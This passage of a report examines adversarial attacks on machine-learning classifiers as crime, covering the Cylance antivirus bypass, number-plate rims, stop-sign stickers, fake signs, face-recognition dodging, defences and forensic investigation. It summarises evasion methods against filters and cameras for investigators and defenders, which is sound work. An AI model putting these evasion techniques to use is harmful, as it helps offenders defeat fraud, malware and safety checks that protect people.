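Suppose a hypothetical crime is rated 0.8 for achievability, 0.6 for defeatability, −0.5 for harm and −0.4 for profit. The first two ratings add up to 1.4 and the last two to −0.9, so the crime scores −0.9, the lower of the two sums. Only crimes that are both likely to succeed and serious get a high score, so an easy crime with small returns stays near the bottom.

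Three of the 18 crimes include adversarial misclassification to some extent, although it was not listed as a crime of its own. *Disrupting AI-controlled systems* was in the top group. Participants rated it high for harm, profit and difficulty of defeat, but lower for achievability, because an attacker would typically need detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. *Tricking face recognition* was in the middle group. Participants rated its harm and profit below average because they expected it to enable mostly small crimes. *Evading AI detection*, such as hiding illegal pornography from a filter, was in the low group. Participants were not convinced that it was achievable, but thought it would be difficult to defeat if it were.

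Another highly rated crime, *driverless vehicles as weapons*, concerned terrorists who override the safety systems of self-driving cars and use the cars to carry out attacks. Its rating is not evidence about the scenario of stickers on stop signs, which is easy to confuse with it.

The ratings compare crimes with one another, so a crime rated "below average" for harm could still do serious harm. The organisers noted that participants tended to rate crimes against one person below crimes that affect many, even when the harm to that person was severe. The achievability ratings are also dated, because Zhou and colleagues and others have since shown how to extract models from phone apps and compute perturbations on them, which removes part of the obstacle for such apps. The ratings are best treated today as the opinions of a well-informed group in 2019.

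### Recorded cases

The strongest evidence that such attacks work against products in use comes from security researchers. In 2019 the company Skylight Cyber studied CylancePROTECT, antivirus software that ran a trained model on the user's own computer, and found that it was strongly biased in favour of a particular video game. The researchers added text from the game's program file to the end of malicious files, which left the malware working. The product then missed all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The case closely fits this form of abuse because the researchers altered only the input and left the model on the device unmodified. Adding the text was much simpler than computing a gradient, although finding the weakness took skill.

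In the Proofpoint case, researchers trained a copy of an email filter. The vulnerability is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. The product wrote its scores into the headers of emails. The researchers collected those headers to get the inputs and scores they needed to train their copy, and could then write messages that the real filter would rate favourably. The entry is useful to engineers because it classifies the leaked scores as a flaw in the product, which a manufacturer can repair without solving the general problem of adversarial examples.

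MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists both cases. It includes exercises by researchers as well as real incidents, so an entry does not by itself show that a crime took place.

A second group of cases involves protest, art or privacy. In 2025 the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan published a video about police camera networks in which a computed pattern on a number plate disrupted plate-reading software but left the number legible to people. Jordan wanted to criticise surveillance, but a driver could copy the pattern to avoid a fine, and plate laws may apply to both. In early 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart with 99 phones along streets in Germany. Google Maps registered the slow phones as a traffic jam and routed cars elsewhere. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol point out that a criminal could divert traffic in the same way. However, the phones reported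 their true positions, so Weckert misled the system with real signals rather than a perturbation.

Cases of crime for gain exist too, but the offenders used other methods:

- In the United States, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, and received at least $3.4 million. To pass the automated identity checks of the company ID.me, he used false driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs. The pictures on the licences matched his face, so the software may have compared them correctly.
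- In China, two people got past the face recognition of a government tax system from 2018 onwards and issued false invoices worth about $77 million. They turned photographs into moving videos and used modified phones to feed these to the system in place of the camera image. That involved tampering with the device.
- Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol mention reports of criminals who use stolen bank accounts only during normal working hours and through internet addresses that the bank trusts. The bank's fraud detection then sees what looks like ordinary behaviour.
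- The same report reproduces advertisements for programs that play songs on Spotify in a human-like pattern to collect royalties without being blocked.

None of the four cases involves an adversarial example, though newspapers might call any of them an attack on AI. In each, somebody used deception to get past an automated check and obtain money. The phishing pages that NIST lists are closer to adversarial examples, but their makers seem to have altered them by hand.

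Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol also searched malware collections for programs that contained common machine learning software or connected to commercial AI services, and found none. This result is weak evidence about the use of adversarial misclassification, even for 2020, because an offender would normally compute the alteration beforehand on another computer, and the finished file would contain no machine learning software.

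### Whether offenders have reason to use the method

Sceptics argue that criminals have easier options. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) objects that much of the research studies abstract games not tied to a specific security problem. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, and has no obvious reason to make only small changes that leave the sign readable.

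In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) present three case studies from industry and conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems with machine learning. As a result, security staff have given adversarial examples a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues object to the assumption that attackers use the methods in research papers, and recommend that researchers take the attacker's costs into account.

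Mirsky and colleagues identified 32 ways attackers could use or abuse AI against organisations and asked 35 people from universities and industry to rank them. The panel considered tools for deceiving people, such as cloned voices of employees, the most significant threat. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol surveyed forum discussions and found that sellers and buyers were interested in bots, game cheats, password guessing and voice cloning. They reported no trade in patterns for deceiving cameras.

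Successful attacks may go unnoticed. Comiter points out that an attack on a content filter triggers no alert, because the material passes through. It is also hard to tell whether a model is under attack or just performing badly, and careful attackers may save a method for important occasions. Maras wrote in January 2026 that there is no standardised worldwide system for collecting or reporting data on AI crime, and that what is known comes from criminal cases, government press releases and news reports.

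This reply is more convincing for some scenarios than for others. A malicious file that passes a filter, or a wanted person whom a camera fails to recognise, may give nobody a reason to investigate. A fatal crash brings investigators to the scene, although they might not think to examine the sign. A stolen bank balance usually leads to a complaint. The possibility of hidden offences weakens the argument from silence, but it is not evidence that the offences occur.

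Another reply is that these attacks are becoming easier. Mirsky and colleagues note that attackers do not need to be experts, because open-source libraries contain many of the methods. One skilled person can also prepare an attack and sell it to others, as criminals already do with malware. But these developments mostly make the computation easier. The offender still has to test the result on the real device, and for a physical object that can mean many visible failures.

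The sceptics' comparison also depends on what the offender needs. Every driver will notice a covered stop sign and somebody will probably report it, while a few stickers may stay up for weeks. A mask defeats an airport camera but draws the attention of the guard next to it, which patterned glasses might not do. Blurring an illegal image gets it past a filter but spoils it for the buyer. Adversarial misclassification is therefore most plausible where a person as well as a machine will see the input and the offender needs that person to notice nothing wrong. Where no person is watching, or where people are easier to deceive than the machine, an investigator should look for a simpler method first.

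## Judging whether a scenario would work against a real product

Experiments on models show which errors are possible. For a crime to follow, the error has to pass from the altered object through the sensor, the model and the rest of the product, and then harm somebody. Five checks follow that path, and a scenario that clearly fails an early one needs no further analysis:

1. *Physical setting.* Does the altered object still cause the error when a real sensor picks it up, in the light and at the distances of the alleged offence?
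2. *Transfer.* Does it work on this product, or only on the model for which somebody computed it?
3. *Effect.* Does the product do anything harmful as a result?
4. *Safeguards.* Does a filter, another sensor or a person catch the error in time?
5. *Alternatives.* Would a cruder trick do as well?

Most published success rates cover only one or two of these questions. Suppose a pattern survives printing and daylight 80% of the time, has a 30% chance of carrying over to the product in question, and leads to a harmful action in half of the cases where it carries over. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12%, before considering safeguards. A headline figure of 80% would be correct for the first step but misleading as an estimate of the overall chance.

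### The physical setting: a rim around a number plate

Kalidasu and Ganapathy wanted to know whether someone with little money and limited technical knowledge could defeat a modern number-plate reader. They printed a patterned rim that surrounds the plate without covering any of it, and tested it against fast-alpr, an open-source reader. The attack was white-box, and they computed the rims for one car, one plate and this one reader.

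The attack cost less than $100, about half of it for professional printing. Commercial AI coding tools wrote all the software from general instructions, so a suspect's lack of programming skill is now weaker evidence of innocence.

One version of the rim was meant to cause any kind of failure, and the other to produce a chosen false number that differed from the real one in only two characters.

| Result | Rim added to photographs digitally | Printed rim, all conditions | Printed rim, best light |
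|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct reads (disruption rim) | 72.5% | 49.2% | 60.0%, in full sun |
| Chosen false number (impersonation rim) | 15.9% | 13.8% | 17.8%, at dusk |

The drops in correct reads are relative to the reader's normal rate. If it normally read 80 of 100 plates correctly, a 49.2% drop would leave about 41 correct.

At night with a camera flash, the disruption rim raised correct reads by 35% and cut the number of undetected plates by 44.3%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think that the rim made the reflective plate easier for the software to locate, and that the plate was easy to read under flash once located. A driver who used the rim to stay anonymous at night might therefore be easier to identify.

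The researchers tested no commercial reader. They decided against it to avoid enabling real harm, and they do not claim that their rims would work on another plate, vehicle or reader. They also leave infrared cameras to future work. The study shows that somebody who has a reader's parameters can cheaply make that reader less accurate. It leaves the transfer check unanswered for a police or toll camera. (Whether the rim is lawful is a separate question.)

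TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes an attempt to confuse Flock's plate-reading cameras, and Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports that the cameras couldn't tell the Toyota was a car. Before relying on a demonstration reported in the press, an investigator would need to know which camera and software version were involved, how many times the car drove past, and how often the same camera recognised it without the pattern.

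The number of cameras matters too. A driver avoiding one toll needs only one plate reader to fail, while a driver escaping a police search needs every reader on the route to fail. Suppose each reader normally reads 90% of plates correctly and the rim halves that to 45%. The chance that five readers all fail is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Readers that take several pictures of each car would lower that chance further.

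### Transfer: four cars on a parking roof

An offender who targets a commercial car usually lacks the model's parameters, so they have to prepare the pattern on a surrogate model. Wang and colleagues ran the first large-scale test of whether such patterns work on commercial cars.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they name five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but not which four they tested. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs (one could recognise both), making five pairs of car and sign.

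Wang and colleagues chose the three published sign-hiding methods that had already worked across different models in physical tests: an improved version of the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and Jia's method from 2022. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models, giving 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with those teams' advice. On the original kind of test, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, about as often as the originals or more often, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the later results.

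The tests took place on top of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times for each combination. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Method | Success on other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
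| Jia | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The method with the best published record never worked in these tests, although its creators had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. The two successful attacks both involved stop signs and the same car, and each worked in all three runs. No sticker prevented that car from recognising the speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues do not know why its stop sign recognition was so weak. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or used an older model design.

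The observed success rate was 100% for two combinations and zero for the other 28, so the 6.67% average is not the chance that a given sticker will fool a given car. An offender who wants to affect traffic in general is unlikely to succeed, but one who owns the susceptible model and tries several stickers on it could find one that works reliably.

Three runs are also too few to exclude occasional success. If a sticker worked half the time, all three runs would still fail one time in eight. The researchers could not do many more runs, because testing each car already took over two hours and the light would have changed. They tested only in good weather and did not test attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another. They informed all four manufacturers of the results, so the susceptible car may have received an update since.

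### Why a whole car can behave differently from its model

Wang and colleagues investigated why the stickers failed so often. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds and then hid the sign. After waiting 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if it were there, displaying the speed limit after passing the spot or keeping the stop sign on the screen until they had passed it.

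Once these cars detect a sign, they evidently store its type and position until they have driven past it. The researchers call this *spatial memorization*. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds.

The design makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. A sticker that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it. A fake sign has to work only once. If the attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *m* independent moments, the two chances are:

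hiding a sign: *p*ᵐ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If the car checks for a sign at ten moments, a sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has to work all ten times, and the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A fake sign with a 10% chance of working at each moment has to work only once, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A test that averages the results for single pictures would rate the sticker nine times as effective, but the fake sign would fool the car almost twice as often.

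The number of chances a car has to detect the sign is the distance from which it can detect the sign, divided by the distance it travels during one detection. If the sign is detectable from 30 metres and a detection takes one second, a car has about two chances at 30 mph and about 13 at 5 mph. The same sticker, with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each detection, would have a 79% chance of hiding it for the whole approach at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. The slow speed on the parking roof may therefore have made the cars look more resistant than they would be on a road.

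The formula assumes that the moments are independent, which is doubtful. Successive pictures show the same sticker in nearly the same light, so a sticker that works at one moment will probably work at the next. In the extreme case, where it works either for the whole approach or not at all, the 90% sticker would still hide the sign in 90% of approaches. The calculation reliably shows that memory favours fake signs, but it can't forecast the result for a particular car.

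When Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the hiding methods, the success rates fell sharply. These figures come from printed signs and research models whose parameters the attacker knew:

| Method | Average over single pictures | After allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues' stickers hid the sign in every picture taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. A car with memory would probably detect the sign as it approached.

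Memory cannot explain all the failures on the parking roof. Both successes were on a car that had it, and no sticker worked on the one car without it. The patterns probably failed to transfer to that car's model.

### Fake signs, and what the car does about them

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested the easier attack, which makes a car detect a road sign where people would not see one. They drove two production cars from leading brands past printed images, ten times for each arrangement, and cleared the stored signs between runs. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

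Some of these images worked less often in the dark. One meant to pass as a stop sign fooled a research model in 85.4% of pictures taken on a sunny day but only 47.8% at night. The lower rate could still be enough against a car that remembers the signs it detects, because the chance of at least one false detection in ten independent moments would be over 99%.

People could see the images. In a survey of 121 people, 21% mistook the fake stop sign for a real one, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. On a real road, some drivers might notice it and remember where it was.

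A false sign on the dashboard does not prove that the attack could cause a crash. In the two production cars, the researchers watched only the display and did not report whether the cars slowed down. The emergency stops described in the paper happened in a driving simulator, where the fake stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs. Older kinds of fake sign caused no stops there, because the software recognised them only at short range, too late to affect its decision. An investigator therefore needs to know how the particular car uses sign recognition. Some cars only inform the driver, who may ignore an absurd limit, while others adjust their speed.

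The same caution applies to other functions of a self-driving car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks made a model miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects over time and plans its route. It also cites a counterexample in which patterns on the road surface made an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. A high error rate in the model is therefore relevant, but it doesn't prove that an attack would be dangerous.

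### Cars that use vision-language models

Older driving systems use separate programs for recognition, prediction and planning. Some newer research systems use one vision-language model to describe the scene and recommend an action, so a visual error may lead more directly to a driving error.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in a simulator. They placed patterned posters on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard, aiming to make the model keep driving towards a pedestrian or steer towards a barrier.

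Posters made for one system had a *transfer rate* of 73% to 91% on the others. The transfer rate is a poster's success rate on another system divided by its success rate on its own, so a poster that works 90% of the time on its own system and 72% on another has a transfer rate of 80%. On a system it was not designed for, a poster still produced the wrong recommendation in 64.7% to 79.4% of the video frames in the critical period, so ignoring brief errors would not have removed the problem.

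These rates describe three open-source research systems with one simulated camera. The hiding stickers that Wang and colleagues tested also worked well on research models, but most of them failed on real cars. The result is still a reason for concern about future products. Two of the three systems had related image-processing components, and posters transferred more strongly between those two. If manufacturers build on the same public models, offenders will find it easier to obtain a good surrogate.

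The printed instructions by Burbano and colleagues succeeded 92.5% of the time on a robotic car in a university building, according to Gadget Review's *Researchers Show Self-Driving Cars Can Be Tricked by a Simple Printed Sign*. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the vehicle was not a production car.

### Face recognition at doors and on phones

Researchers have tried both dodging and impersonation on commercial face recognition products.

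*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of dodging on a commercial camera. Five volunteers whom the camera normally recognised held a phone showing a computed pattern near their mouths. The researchers had no access to the camera's model and computed the patterns using three public models. Each volunteer tried five patterns, five times each. The two versions of the paper's new method prevented correct recognition in 48% and 56% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for patterns from three older methods shown on the same phone. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face was not enough by itself.

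Holding a bright phone in front of the mouth would not open a door, since it only stopped the camera from recognising somebody who was allowed in. It could help someone get past a camera used to find wanted people, but they would have to walk around with the phone held up, which a guard might notice, and it would fail about half the time. The study also involved only one type of camera.

Impersonation requires more preparation. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, a 2023 study of 3D-printed face pieces, tested two popular phones and two automated surveillance systems without naming their makers. Volunteers wore printed pieces over part of the face, each made for a specific wearer and victim. Impersonation succeeded for 23 of 50 pairs of wearer and victim on one product, and for 6, 7 and 3 out of 10 on the other three. The pieces' realistic three-dimensional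 shape, which flat glasses and photographs lack, helps against systems that measure depth.

These results make it plausible that a determined offender with a good picture of a phone's owner and access to a suitable printer could impersonate the owner. They do not establish a success rate for phones sold today, because the tested products are at least three years old and three of the four tests involved only ten pairs. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that physical attacks on face recognition still often require special equipment, manufacturing or a separate computation for each person. Most thieves would find it easier to watch the owner type the passcode.

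A newer method avoids the computation. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used a sheet of glass to reflect another person's face into the camera's view. They report high rates of impersonation against five open-source face recognition models. The images also got past software designed to detect masks, photographs and blended faces, though success varied by program.

The researchers filmed photographs on a laptop screen instead of living people, and they used no hardware that measures depth directly. They argue that living people would have produced the same results. That may be true for an ordinary camera, but a depth sensor would register a face and a flat screen differently. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about phones with such sensors.

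### What defences cost the offender

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack. It may force an offender to use a more conspicuous pattern, buy more equipment or make more attempts in public, each of which makes the crime less attractive and easier to detect.

Adversarial training can make small perturbations much less effective, so the offender needs a larger alteration, which people are more likely to notice. It also requires more computing and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

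An adversarially trained model can score well in a test that allows only small changes to each pixel and still fail against a sticker. An engineer who relies on such a score should check what size and type of alteration the test covered, and whether it included printed objects.

*Input cleaning* tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the model. It is easy to add because it does not require retraining. Ma and colleagues tested common methods, including compression, blurring and added noise, against their fake signs. At high strength, most of these methods reduced the attack's success, but some fake signs still worked. Large, smooth shapes survive blurring better than faint pixel changes, so this defence probably hinders someone who prints a pattern less than someone who alters a digital file.

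Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest compressing and sharpening pictures to protect plate readers, and limiting how strongly any feature can influence the model. They did not test either measure on their rim.

Other defences look for suspicious areas and remove them. Ma and colleagues tried three against their fake signs and found that strong protection could ruin the product:

| Defence | Fake signs that still worked | Genuine signs that the model still detected |
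|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | Not given |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

With NutNet, the car would miss almost every real sign, which is what many offenders would want. A manufacturer's claim that a filter blocks most attacks is therefore incomplete unless it includes the system's results on ordinary inputs.

Because a car's sign recognition remembers the signs it detects, the same filter may be adequate against a sticker that hides a sign but nearly useless against a fake sign. A defence against the sticker needs to restore detection only once. If it has a 30% chance of doing so at each of ten independent moments, the car will detect the sign in 97% of approaches. A defence against a fake sign has to block every false detection. If it has a 90% chance of doing so at each of ten such moments, at least one false detection will still get through in 65% of approaches.

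### Several sensors, and attacks designed for the defence

A printed pattern made for a camera does not normally affect a *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Manufacturers can compare camera and lidar data, for example to check whether a pedestrian in the camera picture is really a flat poster. According to Gadget Review, current production vehicles rely on several sensors to protect against purely visual attacks.

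Lidar helps less with road signs, because it can detect a board beside the road but usually can't read the speed limit on it. A map of known signs would be a better check. However, for 12 of the 13 car brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system combines the camera with any other source to recognize signs. They also ruled out maps as an explanation for their failed attacks, since no map would have contained temporary signs on a parking roof.

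An offender can try to deceive several sensors at once. According to *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers have built physical objects that cause matching errors in the camera and the lidar, and have shaped false lidar signals to agree with what the camera detects. Such attacks remove the disagreement between sensors that the safeguard relies on. But they require more equipment and more knowledge of the vehicle than a sticker does, so a second sensor can still stop a casual offender.

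An *adaptive* attack takes a known defence into account. The offender looks for an alteration that causes a misclassification even with the defence in place. Researchers have broken published defences this way, including those that merely concealed the gradient.

ContraNet, a defence that Ma and colleagues also tested, checks whether the model's answer fits the visible content of the picture. It caught the fake signs without lettering but missed some with letters, even where people could not read the letters as the word on a real sign. Ma and colleagues suggest making models depend more on a sign's text. An offender would then have to include readable text, which would make the fake look more like an ordinary counterfeit sign that drivers could recognise and report.

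The value of a manufacturer's claim that a product has a defence depends mainly on whether the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to get around it. A test with old stickers shows only that those stickers fail. That result may be relevant if the suspect downloaded an old pattern, but not if the suspect had months to experiment on the same product.

### Whether a cruder trick would do

Simple methods sometimes work better than computed ones. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing pictures from two lenses. A repeating pattern can make the software match the wrong parts of the two pictures. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the pattern as simple black-and-white stripes.

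On the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of exposure was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving software package. The attack was also feasible at up to 40 km/h in a simulator, and existing defences did not stop it.

This is a borderline case of adversarial misclassification. The offender alters the input and leaves the device intact, but the resulting error is in an estimated distance rather than a label. The stripes also worked against conventional matching software that contains no trained model, and making them required no gradients, surrogate model or machine learning software.

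*Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026) describes research in which rapid pulses from a strong torch made cameras produce dark, overexposed or distorted pictures. The targets included an iPhone 16, road cameras and self-driving cars. This is closer to blinding a camera than to misclassification, and it would not help somebody who needs one particular wrong answer, but it may be enough for a burglar who only wants an unusable recording.

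A computed pattern keeps its advantage when people must not notice anything wrong. An offender who wants to slow cars on a motorway could put up a counterfeit 5 km/h sign. Cars with sign recognition might display the limit, but human drivers would find it absurd and could report it within minutes. An image that people see as an advertisement but cars classify as a speed limit sign could stay up much longer. The offender would still need cars that misread the image and slow down in response.

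## Investigating a suspected case

A suspected case usually begins with an error by the device, such as a car driving past a stop sign or a door opening for a stranger. The investigator must then determine whether somebody caused the error by altering what the sensor picked up. Some evidence lasts for years and some disappears within a second, so the order of the work matters.

### Why this abuse leaves little behind

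An offender who poisons a model changes both the training data and the finished model, and investigators can examine both. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes methods that aim to identify which participant submitted a poisoned update when many participants train a model together. These methods typically need gradient records that the developer stored during training.

The finished model can also contain evidence. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, trained image classifiers for an imaginary drone that drops a parcel on a person. In one version, the attacker replaced the training pictures for the class that triggers the drop. The overall error rate stayed at 44%, but the error rate on normal pictures of that class rose from 40% to 99%. In a subtler version, the attacker kept the normal pictures and added others. The error rate for the class was then 42%,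 too close to the original 40% to expose the tampering.

Adversarial misclassification leaves no traces in the model or its training data, because the offender does not tamper with either. The evidence consists of the altered object, the picture the sensor took of it, the model's output and any traces of the offender's preparations. Many devices discard the picture once the model has processed it, and a sticker on the object can be removed in seconds.

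### AI forensics and the investigator's access

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed a new branch of digital forensics for failures in systems that use AI. One of its basic questions is whether a failure resulted from malicious actions. They divided the field by what the examiner studies: the training, the hardware and software platform, the surrounding application, or the model. An altered road sign has no obvious place in this scheme, but the scheme does include the condition of the sensors and the usage logs, which would both matter in such a case.

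Schneider and Breitinger mention a sticker that makes a drone drop its parcel in the wrong place, but they leave such cases out because the field is "well researched". Researchers had studied how to carry out these attacks much more than how to investigate them afterwards.

Staeves and colleagues rated how well current techniques answer different forensic questions. They judged established techniques sufficient for finding out whether somebody replaced a model during deployment and for obtaining stored inputs, outputs and logs. Linking a system's action to a particular input, however, requires new techniques. An investigator may therefore find it easier to rule out a swapped model than to prove that an input such as a sticker caused the error.

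*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. A white-box investigator has the model's parameters, training data and development records. A grey-box investigator has logs and other material from the product in use, and a black-box investigator has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. The paper's process is a first proposal, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

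In this section, "white-box" and "black-box" describe the investigator's access to the model, which may differ from the offender's. A burglar who extracted the model from a door lock had white-box access, even if the police can only show faces to the lock and see whether it opens. The reverse can also happen, as when a manufacturer with full access to its own lock investigates a burglar who worked from a surrogate model. A case report should state whose access each term describes.

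The manufacturer will often have the best access to the system, but it has an interest in the result. A finding that a criminal caused the error may look better for the company than a finding that its product misreads worn signs.

### The object and the scene

The investigator should photograph the object in place, from the height and distance at which the device would have sensed it, and note the time, weather and light. The object itself is better evidence than a photograph, which loses some of the colour and fine detail on which a pattern may depend. Taking down the whole sign is safer than peeling off the stickers, since their exact position can matter. (The highway authority will have to put up a replacement at once.)

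A strange pattern at the scene does not prove an attack. Most stickers on signs are ordinary vandalism, and a sticker may have been there for months without affecting any car. Finding nothing is also inconclusive, because an attacker who showed a pattern on a phone or wore patterned glasses leaves with the evidence, and a sound is gone once it has played.

### The sensor record, the model version and the logs

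The most urgent digital task is to stop the device from changing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an *order of volatility*, which ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. For a camera, the model's intermediate calculations come first, because the next picture may overwrite them. The ranking continues with data on its way to a server, the device's working memory, the logs, the model file and finally the training data.

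Disconnecting the device from the network prevents an update. Switching it off is riskier because it clears the working memory and can undo some kinds of tampering. The investigator should copy any stored pictures, the model file and the software that prepares pictures for the model, record a hash of each, and ask the manufacturer to keep the same version.

A version number in a log is weaker evidence than the model file, especially if the model runs on a server. The provider may have replaced the model without telling anyone, in which case investigators would test a different model from the one that made the mistake. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the version and settings that produced it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that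 could support this. The provider commits to a particular model, and a checker compares a record of the calculation with that commitment. In experiments, the check detected unfalsified records that came from a substitute model. The method only helps if the provider set it up before the incident.

Logs may hold the model's answer, its score and the time. Logging is often optional, so an empty log does not mean that nothing happened. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, though its obligations take effect in stages.

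Staeves and colleagues advise starting with ordinary documents, such as test results, audits and version histories, because investigators already know how to analyse them. They tested their approach on the public files from the investigation of the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona. They identified 30 items about the AI system, of which only four were sensor data or records of the model's output. The rest were mostly policies, procedures and technical descriptions.

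Much of that inquiry concerned the company and its safety driver, so the proportions may differ when the suspect is an outsider. The documents are still useful. If the manufacturer's own tests show that the model often misses clean signs in low sun, an innocent explanation becomes more likely.

### Replaying the input

If the device saved the picture, the investigator can run it through the same model version to see whether the error recurs. If it does, the picture was enough to cause the error, and a temporary hardware fault becomes a less likely explanation. This test does not show which part of the picture was responsible.

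A correct classification on replay does not rule out an attack, because the stored copy may differ from the picture that the model misread. Compression may have removed a faint perturbation, or the copy may have been captured a fraction of a second earlier or later. The replay also has to include the original cropping, resizing and colour correction, because these steps can change the model's output.

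If there is no stored picture, the investigator can put the object back and point a device of the same type at it. Schneider and Breitinger distinguish access to the suspect system from access to a similar one, and warn that an identical model can be hard to obtain. Retraining the same design on the same data can produce a different model because of random starting values, data order and small variations in hardware calculations. This is less of a problem with mass-produced devices, since another unit with the same version normally has the same model file.

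A re-enactment needs enough runs, with and without the adversarial pattern, to distinguish the pattern's effect from chance errors. If a car misses one clean stop sign in 500 but misses the stickered sign in eight of ten test drives, chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. However, ten correct readings of the stickered sign would not prove that the sticker was harmless on the day of the incident if it had begun to fade by the time of the test or the test took place in brighter light.

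### Small changes and automatic detectors

The next step is to change the recorded picture a little at a time and see which changes restore the correct classification, though no single change is decisive.

| Change to the picture | Result that points to the pattern | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Paint out the pattern digitally | The right answer returns | The pattern may be innocent graffiti |
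| Replace the pattern with a plain patch of the same size | The right answer returns | The patch may hide less of the sign's lettering |
| Blur or shift the whole picture slightly | The right answer returns | Ordinary borderline errors also disappear, while patterns made for outdoor use may survive |
| Paste the pattern onto a picture of a clean sign | The same error appears | A digital copy leaves out printing, distance and light |

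Researchers have also built automatic detectors for adversarial examples. *NeuroTrace* (2026) presents one that examines a record of the model's internal calculations, because adversarial examples tend to disturb the relations between the model's layers. Making this record takes time, so the method currently suits later analysis better than live protection. It also requires access to the model's internals, and the results do not establish that it would detect inputs designed to evade it.

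*On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a detection method that needs only about 50 training samples and no changes to the model. The method looks for a trace specific to attacks that take repeated gradient steps, so a negative result does little to rule out an adversarial pattern made another way.

False alarms are a danger to innocent suspects. The detector in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) also tries to identify the attack method. It correctly identified some of the stronger attacks 99.9% of the time, but recognised only 86.4% of clean images as clean. Suppose police examine 1,000 misread signs, of which ten carry adversarial patterns. Even if the detector flagged all ten, at this rate it would also flag about 135 of the other 990, so about 93% of the flagged signs would have no adversarial pattern.

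### Records of repeated queries

An offender who uses the system's answers to develop an attack may have sent it hundreds or thousands of similar pictures. *Stateful detection* records queries and looks for series of similar ones. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a detector that computes short fingerprints of each query and compares them with those of earlier queries. The detector often raised an alarm after a handful of queries, although the attack would have needed several thousand to succeed.

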